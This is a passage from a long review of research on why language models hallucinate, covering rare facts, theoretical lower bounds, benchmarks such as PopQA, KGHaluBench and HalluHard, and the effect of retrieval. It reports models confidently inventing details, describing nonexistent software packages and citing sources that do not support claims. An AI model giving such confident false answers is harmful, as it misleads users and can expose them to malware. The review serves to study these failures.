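People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on those that had had few. This is good evidence that repetition in the training text causes a model to learn a fact.

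Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that on questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, matching a person's accuracy would take a model with over 10^18 parameters, more than five million times the size of BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15, nearly 6,000 times BLOOM's size. Such a long extrapolation can't be precise, and the result varied with the test and the model family. The researchers didn't expect more text to help much either, because collecting five times as much usually brought small gains and different collections covered largely the same facts.

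Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about size in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, about 14,000 questions drawn from the public database Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the full set, accuracy was 25% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 35% for a later version of GPT-3. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it was 15% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 16% for the 20-billion-parameter one and 19% for GPT-3. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, because a model can often infer a person's nationality from their name.

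Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models reliably learn less popular facts, but that no model of practical size would reliably learn the most obscure ones. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, called scaling "highly beneficial" for rare facts. The two teams may have been describing different degrees of rarity. Somebody typed every question in Natural Questions into a search engine, while a random entry in Wikidata may interest almost nobody. The PopQA comparison also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because the researchers, to save money, gave it no sample questions, while the smaller models got 15. But even GPT-3 failed to answer about four in five of the least popular questions correctly.

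### Facts the model has definitely seen

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, the fact may have been missing from its training text, or the model may not have retained it. Researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know exactly what the text contained. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training their own models only on entries from a database. Each entry had a subject, a relation and an answer, such as an album, "track" and the name of a song. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and each pass through the data included every entry exactly once. The researchers counted a completion as a hallucination if it matched none of the answers in the training data.

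On the smallest dataset, of about 6.5 million entries, the largest and longest-trained model still got wrong about 5% of the facts it had trained on. On facts it had not seen, every model was wrong at least 50% of the time. Reducing the error rate on training facts to 5% took a model about ten times as large as the Chinchilla rule recommends for that amount of data. It also took at least 20 passes through the data, whereas developers usually make one or a few. Further passes eventually made the models worse on unseen facts.

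The researchers could reduce the 5% to about 1.5% by having the model always choose its most probable token. But when an entry had several right answers, such as a paper's authors, the model then produced fewer of them.

Training a model of fixed size on ten times as many facts raised the share it got wrong. A larger collection of web text adds new rare facts as well as more mentions of familiar ones, so some of a larger model's extra capacity is used to store the extra facts.

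Unlike this database, ordinary text repeats many facts in different words, and Hron and colleagues thought that this repetition probably reduces hallucination. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones. The experiment is most informative about facts that the training text mentions only once, and it suggests that scaling up the usual training recipe will leave many errors about them.

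The same team trained separate models to detect whether an answer was a hallucination. Larger detectors did better, but the hallucinations of larger models were harder to detect. This seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models are better at estimating whether their own answers are true. One possible explanation is that a larger model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes look more like its correct answers.

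### A lower limit that does not depend on size

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that some errors would remain even if the training text contained no falsehoods, regardless of the model's size or how it works. The result concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. One of the paper's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't mention her lunch, even a very intelligent model can't work out what she ate.

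The proof starts by estimating how many such facts are missing from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you hide each statement in the text in turn, its fact will be missing from the remaining text only if it appeared exactly once. So the share of statements whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement you come across will contain a fact the text lacks.

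Suppose that a training text contains 10 million statements of people's birthdays. Two million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else, and the other eight million repeat the birthdays of 500,000 better-known people. The chance that the next birthday statement will be new is then about 2 million out of 10 million, or 20%. (This is a share of statements. In this example, 80% of the people appear only once.)

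A well-calibrated model therefore gives a total probability of about 20% to birthday statements it has not seen. But it cannot tell which of these are true, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. So when it generates text according to its probabilities, about 20% of its birthday statements will be new, and nearly all of those will be false.

A model could avoid these errors by only repeating its training text, but it would then predict new text badly, and pretraining rewards good prediction. Pretraining also tends to make a model calibrated, because if the model consistently gave too much probability to the statements it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss.

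OpenAI's 2025 paper on why models hallucinate, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, excluding those answered with "I don't know". E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, s is 20%, E is 364 and N is 10 million. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero and the limit is 20% − 0.5% − 4.2%, or about 15%. With a billion examples and the same s, the limit would be about 19%. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to the limit. With 10 million examples, such a model could keep its error rate to about 20.4%.

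The formula does not include the number of parameters, so making a model larger can't by itself get it below the limit. More training text would help only if it reduced s, and it might not. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as more data is collected. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which leaves fewer repetitions.

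The 2025 paper also explains why models rarely make some other kinds of mistake. It compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the test it imagines, half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors, and the model's own probabilities serve as the judge: any statement above a certain probability counts as valid. The result, leaving out small corrections, is:

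error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

If the model can't recognise the true birthdays of people it hasn't seen, and these make up 20% of the true statements, it misjudges about 10% of the whole test. Doubling that gives the 20% from before. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and use to judge spelling accurately, so the formula allows it to write with hardly any misspellings. Counting the letters in a word also follows a rule, but some models have trouble applying it. A better model is a remedy for errors like these, but not for errors about arbitrary facts.

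### What the limit leaves open

Most importantly, the limit does not apply to a model that abstains when it should. As OpenAI's paper points out, a program makes no errors if it looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". In the birthday example, a developer could train the model to decline whenever it has not learned the date. Few users would mind that such a model was no longer calibrated in the sense of the proof, which requires its answers to follow the proportions in the training text.

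Kalai and Vempala's result applies to base models, which have had only pretraining, and they wrote that it does not mean hallucination is inevitable. They argued that post-training might be needed to deal with the hallucinations that remain. This supports further training as a possible cure more than it supports larger models, although the way developers grade models can discourage them from declining to answer.

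The limit also doesn't rule out gains from scale on facts that appear more than once in the training data. Invented books and articles were among the most notorious hallucinations of 2023, but a real publication usually appears in many places, such as the author's website and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get such references wrong, and suggested that limited capacity might be to blame. If so, larger models should make fewer of these errors. The same goes for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

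*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that one version of Kalai and Vempala's result weakens as the number of training documents grows. With enough documents, the result gives no limit unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of the unseen facts. The error rate in the formula also assumes that people ask a chatbot about the same mixture of facts as the training text contains. The rate will be lower if they ask mostly about celebrities and much higher if they ask mostly about their neighbours.

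### Larger models avoid fewer questions

If models can avoid the limit by abstaining, it matters whether they abstain more as they develop. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that they abstained less, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The researchers tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the BLOOM family, the most recent from 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and text edits such as alphabetizing a list. The researchers worded each task in 15 ways and classified the responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

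The larger models with more post-training gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but often answered wrongly instead, so wrong answers made up a larger share of all responses. The GPT-3 family showed the same pattern on TruthfulQA, where larger models answered more questions and gave more false answers.

However, the "avoidant" category covers not only refusals and admissions of ignorance but also responses that wander off without addressing the question, which early models often produced. Such rambling is not an admission of uncertainty. Part of the decline in avoidance is therefore an improvement in following instructions, and it would be wrong to conclude that models simply became less cautious as they grew.

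The change still left users worse off, because a plausible wrong answer is harder to spot than a rambling one. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking the models' answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Users couldn't avoid errors by asking only easy questions, either. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty, after adjusting for guesses on the multiple-choice science questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

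Post-training probably accounts for much of this. LLaMA and BLOOM include nine pairs of models of the same size that differ in post-training, and on the study's overall measures, the models with post-training formed a separate group from those without. If so, the larger models got more answers right because of their size, and post-training taught models to answer even when they didn't have the right answer.

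### Right subject, wrong details

By 2026 researchers could test much larger models and distinguish more kinds of error. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, picked subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, the facts were his occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check first compared the response with a description of the subject to see whether the model was writing about the right thing. If it was, a second check looked for the three facts.

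The table gives error rates in percent. The two columns on the left are averages for groups of models, and the other two compare models from one Meta family. The rate for wrong subjects excludes questions the model declined to answer.

| | Models with 8–32 billion parameters | Larger commercial models | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | 54.8 | 11.9 | 43.6 | 10.9 |
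| Wrong details | about 51.5 | about 27 | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Errors about the subject fell by about 78% between the two groups, while errors of detail fell by a little under half. The companies do not disclose the sizes of their commercial models, which also differ from the small models in training. The two Llama models are a better test of the effect of size, and they show almost the same pattern. The larger one declined more questions, 38% against 31%, but the difference is too small to explain the improvement.

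The gap between the two kinds of error may be partly an effect of the method. The test checks details only when a model gets the subject right. Small models do this mostly for well-known subjects, whose details are easier, while large models also do it for obscure ones, so they are tested on harder details. If every model were tested on details of the same subjects, the larger models' advantage might well be greater. The test also counts omitted facts as wrong, so the error rate for details includes some omissions as well as false statements.

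Error rates also depended heavily on factors other than size. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 both have about 70 billion parameters, but Llama 3.3 got the subject wrong 27% of the time and Qwen2.5 55%. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, got it wrong more than twice as often as the Llama model with 405 billion. GPT-5 mini had a slightly lower error rate than the full GPT-5 (7.7% versus 8.2%), but it declined to answer half of the questions, compared with a tenth for GPT-5.

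The stronger models' remaining errors are mostly isolated mistakes. The share of responses with two or three wrong facts fell from 53% in the small models to 19% in the more capable ones, but 40% of the more capable models' responses still had exactly one. Robertson and colleagues thought this created a false sense of reliability, which is close to Emily Bender's 2023 prediction that the remaining failures would be harder to notice. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the automatic check of the subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, though the check of the facts agreed 88% of the time.

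### Packages that do not exist

Some questions have no right answer to recall, so the model must notice that the premise is false. To test this, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 impossible programming requests and gave them to 17 models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some were for things mathematically proven to be impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package (ready-made software that programmers download) that nobody had published. The table shows how often the models wrote code anyway, in percent.

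| | 7 billion parameters or fewer | 14–32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84 | 49 | 32 |
| Plausible things that do not exist | 88 | 71 | 61 |
| Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100 | 90 | 85 |

One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, gave installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on that request. Such errors are also a security risk because an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to accept.

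The table exaggerates the effect of size. The small models date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026, so the large ones also benefited from newer training methods. A better comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which come from the same family and had similar training. Both failed on 46% of requests overall. The larger model failed slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26%, against 30% for the smaller one), but did no better on things that do not exist (80%, against 79%). One pair isn't conclusive, but it suggests that much of the improvement in the table came from something other than size.

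The difference between the two kinds of request fits the findings of the rare-fact studies. Textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts often repeat the famous impossibility results, so a model has plenty of chances to learn them, but hardly any text states that a particular package does not exist. To be certain that one doesn't, a model would have to know every package that does, and even then someone might have published a new one after its training ended. Dasu and colleagues therefore recommend checking package names against the official registries regardless of model size.

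The models handled a misspelled version of a real package name correctly 86% of the time, but accepted a well-spelled invented JavaScript package 94% of the time. In 1,547 responses to similar requests that were possible, they wrongly refused only once. Their failure rate also varied with the wording of the request, from 64% when it was presented as an example for internal documentation to 43% when the user said they were learning the language.

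MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, did much better than the rest, failing on only 31% of the requests about things that do not exist. But it also reached its output limit before answering 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 that had a valid solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 is even larger and accepted all the invented JavaScript and Rust packages, so size alone can't explain MiniMax-M3's success.

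### Errors within a long answer

All these tests count errors across many questions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, instead tracked the error rate through a single long response and concluded that "bigger language models are less reliable", a broader claim than the preprint's numbers support.

He had models from three families write long answers to open-ended questions, and used Claude with web search to check each claim. He then estimated how often claims were false at the start of a response and by what percentage that rate had risen by the end. The first two columns of figures below are his estimates for the Qwen3 family on a question set called LongFact++. The other two are approximations calculated from them.

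| Parameters | False at the start (%) | Relative rise (%) | False at the end (%) | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0 | 14 | 72 | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3 | 49 | 57 | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5 | 87 | 49 | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2 | 97 | 42 | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7 | 82 | 34 | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1 | 153 | 28 | 17 |

Over the course of a response, the largest model's error rate rises by 153%, compared with 14% for the smallest. The relative rise is so large partly because the largest model starts with a low error rate. It still ends with a much lower rate than the smallest model, 28% compared with 72%, and each model in the table ends with a lower rate than the next smaller one. In percentage points, the rise is greatest for the model with 4 billion parameters and doesn't increase steadily with size beyond that.

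Because accuracy declines within a response, someone who checks the first paragraph of the largest model's answer and finds it accurate will tend to trust the rest too much. They would misjudge a small model's answer less, because its errors are obvious from the start.

Chakrabarti also found that false claims tend to come in runs. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. This counts against the assumption in LeCun's argument that errors are independent. Here too, the ratio rises while the underlying rates fall. Between those two models, the chance that a claim was false after a true one dropped from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives a drop from about 80% to about 50% after a false claim.

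A run of false claims might only mean that the model has reached a subject it learned little about. To test whether one error leads to another, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. A stronger model scored each possible next token. Where the two models' predictions diverged sharply, he reduced the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping their average disagreement the same. In six models, this cut the share of false claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%. This is evidence that some errors come from how a model selects tokens and not from what it failed to learn. The method is not yet a practical remedy, since anyone who could run the stronger model could simply ask it the question. No one had checked a sample of the automatic verdicts by hand, which Chakrabarti lists as future work.

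## 2020 to 2026: giving models documents and web search

No model, however large, learns every rare fact. Developers can address this with retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages and giving them to the model before or while it answers. By 2025 the best-known chatbots could all search the web, so the same model can look reliable in a test that allows searching and unreliable in one that doesn't.

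### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

A typical system has five steps, and each can fail.

1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into a search query. If the user asks "When did she win it?", the query has to say who "she" is. Some models decide for themselves whether to search, and may answer from memory when they shouldn't.
2. **Search.** A search engine returns a list of pages. The right page may be missing or out of date, and the wrong page may rank first.
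3. **Selection.** Whole pages are often too long, so the system cuts them into passages and puts the most relevant ones in the prompt. The crucial table or footnote may get left out.
4. **Answer.** The model writes its answer with the passages in front of it. It can misread a passage or add details from memory.
5. **Citation.** The model names its sources. A source may be real and on the right subject without supporting the sentence it is attached to.

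*HalluHard*, a test of long answers with citations by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), includes an example of the last failure. A model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, to support the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it says the reference answers should not change over time.

Errors can also come from the web. On his blog, Willison (2025) describes a chatbot whose first answers were wrong because they correctly summarised pages containing misinformation. He doesn't call these hallucinations, but they misinform the user as imitative falsehoods do, except that the mistake comes from a search result instead of the training text. He recommends asking the model for the evidence for and against the claim, which makes it look further.

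A simple formula shows how the steps combine. Let s be the chance that the search puts the right passage in front of the model, r the chance that the model then answers correctly, and m the chance that it answers correctly without the passage:

accuracy = s × r + (1 − s) × m

Suppose a small model knows 20% of the answers (m = 0.2), the search succeeds 90% of the time, and the model reads a good passage correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 20% to 87.5%. A larger model that knows 40% of the answers and reads correctly 98% of the time gets 92.2%. Without search, the larger model would be 20 points better than the small one. With search it is about five points better. (In practice m would be lower when a search fails, because the questions that defeat a search engine tend to be obscure.)

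### The first systems

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its usual name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to represent each one as a list of numbers. A second network did the same for the question, and the system picked the passages whose numbers matched it best. BART, a small language model, then answered using each passage in turn, and the system combined the results:

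p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a passage. If one passage has a weight of 0.7 and makes "Florence" 90% likely, and another has a weight of 0.3 and makes it 20% likely, the combined probability of "Florence" is 0.63 + 0.06, or 69%.

Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system had about 626 million trainable parameters and scored 68.0% on TriviaQA. T5, with 11 billion parameters and no documents, had scored 60.5% at best. GPT-3 scored slightly higher, at 71.2%, but was about 280 times as large as the retrieval system. On the more fine-grained Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9% and the retrieval system 44.5%. The comparison with GPT-3 slightly favors retrieval, because Lewis and colleagues had trained their system on these kinds of questions, while GPT-3 was only given examples in its prompt.

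Lewis and colleagues also swapped the documents without retraining the model. They asked who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly with a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, and at most 12% with a copy from the wrong year. Making a model larger could not provide this advantage, because size doesn't help with events after training ends.

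*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) tested retrieval in conversation instead of on quiz questions. Human raters found that retrieval reduced the number of responses with invented facts by more than 60%.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022, *LaMDA*) tested Google's LaMDA, a family of conversational models with up to 137 billion parameters. They measured "groundedness", the share of factual claims that an authoritative outside source supports. Larger models held better conversations, but size improved groundedness much less. Groundedness improved significantly when the researchers trained the models further and gave them access to a search system, a calculator and a translator. The model drafted a reply, sent queries to these tools, and then revised the draft. Because the researchers added the training and the tools together,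 the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but it is clear early evidence against the claim that scaling would be enough.

### Larger models made better use of a browser

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, and then wrote an answer with references. OpenAI trained it to imitate people doing this. The model then wrote several answers to each question, and OpenAI used a reward model like InstructGPT's to select the best one.

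OpenAI tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that it had not been trained on. Larger GPT-3 models had been less truthful on this test than smaller ones. The largest WebGPT, with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 75% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 54%. If all its false answers were informative, about 32% of its informative answers were false, compared with 66% for GPT-3 with its best prompt and 81% with the default prompt.

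Larger WebGPT models gave answers that were both truthful and informative more often, whereas for GPT-3 that share had stayed at 18% or 19% from 1.3 billion parameters upwards. Larger WebGPT models weren't truthful more often overall, but they gave informative answers more often and empty ones less often, without stating more falsehoods. Larger GPT-3 models had stated many more falsehoods than smaller ones.

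One plausible explanation is that larger models are better at whatever they are trained to do. OpenAI trained WebGPT to find and quote evidence that people would accept, so larger versions did this better, just as larger versions of GPT-3 were better at reproducing web text, including its myths. On this view, the 2021 result showed that size does not correct a training objective that does not reward truth, rather than that large models are inherently less truthful.

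Some of WebGPT's improvement with size must be due to the larger models choosing from more candidate answers, though. The smallest model, with 760 million parameters, chose from 4 candidates and the largest from 64, so the largest used about 3,700 times as much computation to answer a question, with only about 230 times as many parameters. The comparison with the GPT-3 models also mixed grading methods, since people graded WebGPT's answers and an automatic grader scored GPT-3's.

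DeepMind's similar system, GopherCite, had less success on the same test. It was a version of Gopher that searched the web and supported its answers with quotations. About 22% of its answers were both truthful and informative, no better than Gopher without search. DeepMind had trained it to give "supported and plausible" answers, while OpenAI had aimed for factual accuracy. This difference matters because the test is built on misconceptions, and it is usually easy to find a page that supports one. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in the GopherCite paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, their model could answer "wings" and quote the advertising slogan as evidence. DeepMind's graders may also have been stricter than those who assessed GPT-3.

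### Short questions are nearly solved with search

Search now removes most errors on questions with a single short answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly without browsing. Fan and colleagues report that it answered 95.1% correctly with web search, which leaves at most 4.9% answered wrongly. The figures come from separate tests, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

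FACTS, a set of tests from Google, supports the same conclusion. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that every model was more accurate with web search than from memory, scoring between 60% and 84% with search. The two parts use different questions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of search. Hacks/Hackers also points out that Google built the benchmark and scored highest on it, though the researchers keep some questions private and accept models from other companies. The website, which is for journalists, warns that newsroom work involves messier material than a benchmark does.

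These tests suit retrieval unusually well because each question has a definite answer, usually on a public page. People also ask chatbots to explain a court ruling or compare treatments, and these requests need answers that have to be pieced together from several sources.

### What happened in finished products

Law was an early test, because lawyers had already cited cases invented by language models in court filings. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers, sold research tools that searched their own databases, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these tools, and GPT-4 without search, on over 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer was false or cited a source that did not support it.

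GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on 33% and Lexis+ AI on 17%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw 42%, and both tools' remaining answers were incomplete. Excluding the incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and about 44% of Westlaw's were hallucinations.

The databases contained real cases, so the tools rarely invented one. A more typical mistake was to present an overturned ruling as current law. For example, Lexis+ AI retrieved a genuine, relevant document but described the 1992 "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had discarded it in 2022.

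For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, were the most common and affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The 20% figure is closer to a hallucination rate, because the 45% also covers faults such as missing context, but even the 20% includes some errors of other kinds.

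In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in its earlier test. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. Products built on broadly comparable technology can evidently differ a lot in how well they use the web.

A single test can also give an unusually good or bad result, because a chatbot's answers can vary from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact therefore asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions covered simple facts and disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

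Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. This is encouraging compared with GPT-3's performance on TruthfulQA, but 22 questions are too few to show that chatbots have stopped repeating misconceptions in general. However, chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

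The error about the four nations is particularly hard to fix with search. A page about England may be accurate, up to date and the top result, but the model still has to account for the possibility that the user could live in Scotland. An outdated answer might come from the model's training data or from an old web page, and an outside tester often can't tell which.

### HalluHard: search finds real sources more reliably than it reads them

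Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 starting questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the first two answers and asks a follow-up question after each, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model must support its factual claims with citations. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran each model on all 200 programming questions but only 100 from each of the other subjects.

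For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks up the source cited for each, and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For programming, a whole answer counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The table gives the results in percent for some of the models.

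| | Research | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 96.9 | 95.3 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
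| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

The 60% average for Claude Opus 4.5 includes true statements with the wrong citation as well as false statements, so it is not the percentage of its statements that were false. Without search, the model has to recall both the source and its contents from memory. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented subjects and does not require citations, models in the GPT-5 family got only about 1% of claims wrong without browsing. The averages also mix results for claims with results for whole answers, so they are useful for comparing models but do not measure the percentage of either that was wrong.

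Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on programming. These increases are weak evidence that search did harm. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.7 points in law, where each figure is based on up to 1,500 claims, and about 2.6 points in programming, with 600 answers. The true margin is wider because claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. The law rate for GPT-5.2-thinking also changed by more than its increase with search when the researchers varied only how much reasoning it did, from 28.8% at the low setting to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

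It is clearer that search did not help everywhere. Law benefited little, and the researchers did not investigate why. Many of the law questions resemble bar exams, and a model can answer these by applying general rules it has already learned. One possible explanation is that a search might add a commentary or an extra case that the model then has to describe accurately.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references and unsupported content separately.

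| | Wrong reference (%) | Content not supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Web search removed about four fifths of the wrong references for both models, but only 30% of the unsupported content for GPT-5.2-thinking and 65% for Opus. Invented papers became much rarer, and most of the remaining errors were about what real papers say. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages than GPT-5.2-thinking, which more often cited the papers themselves. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, and a specialist might prefer GPT-5.2-thinking's references.

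Users are unlikely to catch these errors. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers, roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. The automatic judge agreed with them on 97% of references but 88% of content, so the figures for content are less certain. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%.

On the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again. The prompt includes the model's earlier answers, so a false citation in one can cause further errors, just as a bad search result can. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, apparently because users' requests narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

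A model also has to detect when it needs to look something up. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to answer wrongly on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model retains some trace of an obscure paper, which is enough to prompt a guess. The finding that most models accept invented software packages seems to conflict with this, but it comes from a different task. A request for code mentions the package only in passing, while a direct question about a paper prompts the model to assess whether it has information about that paper.

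### Size and search correct different errors

In HalluHard, GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5-nano by 24.5 points on law and 20.7 on programming, but by only 5.8 on research and 2.5 on medicine. Web search lowered Opus's rate by more than 54 points on both research and medicine, by 11.8 on law, and not at all on programming. The two GPT-5 models may differ in training as well as size, but the contrast with search is large. A bigger model helps greatly where the task depends on rules and patterns that recur throughout its training text, but it helps little with recalling what a particular guideline or paper says, which requires the document itself.

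The claim that scale would suffice was about what a model could store in its parameters. Retrieval therefore bypasses that claim, because it makes such storage less important. For example, the 2020 retrieval system beat a model many times its size, and on PopQA's obscure subjects, smaller models with documents did better than much larger ones without them. Without search, nearly eliminating errors on SimpleQA would have required models to memorise vastly more facts, and the studies of rare facts give no reason to expect such a gain.

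The results give more support to a weaker claim, that larger models will hallucinate less once they have the right tools and training. WebGPT's results support it, subject to the reservation about its extra candidate answers. HalluHard is inconclusive because Fan and colleagues ran only two models with search, both of them among the strongest. They could not include Gemini because their judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open models' APIs had no built-in search. A better test would give several sizes of one model the same search engine and the same number of attempts.

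Whether a correct answer came from memory or from a web page matters less for predictions that named a date but no cause, since users don't mind which it was. But some questions, such as the birthday of a private person, aren't answered on any web page. When a search finds nothing useful, the model, like one without search, can avoid a falsehood only by saying that it doesn't know.

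## 2025: some reasoning models give more wrong answers

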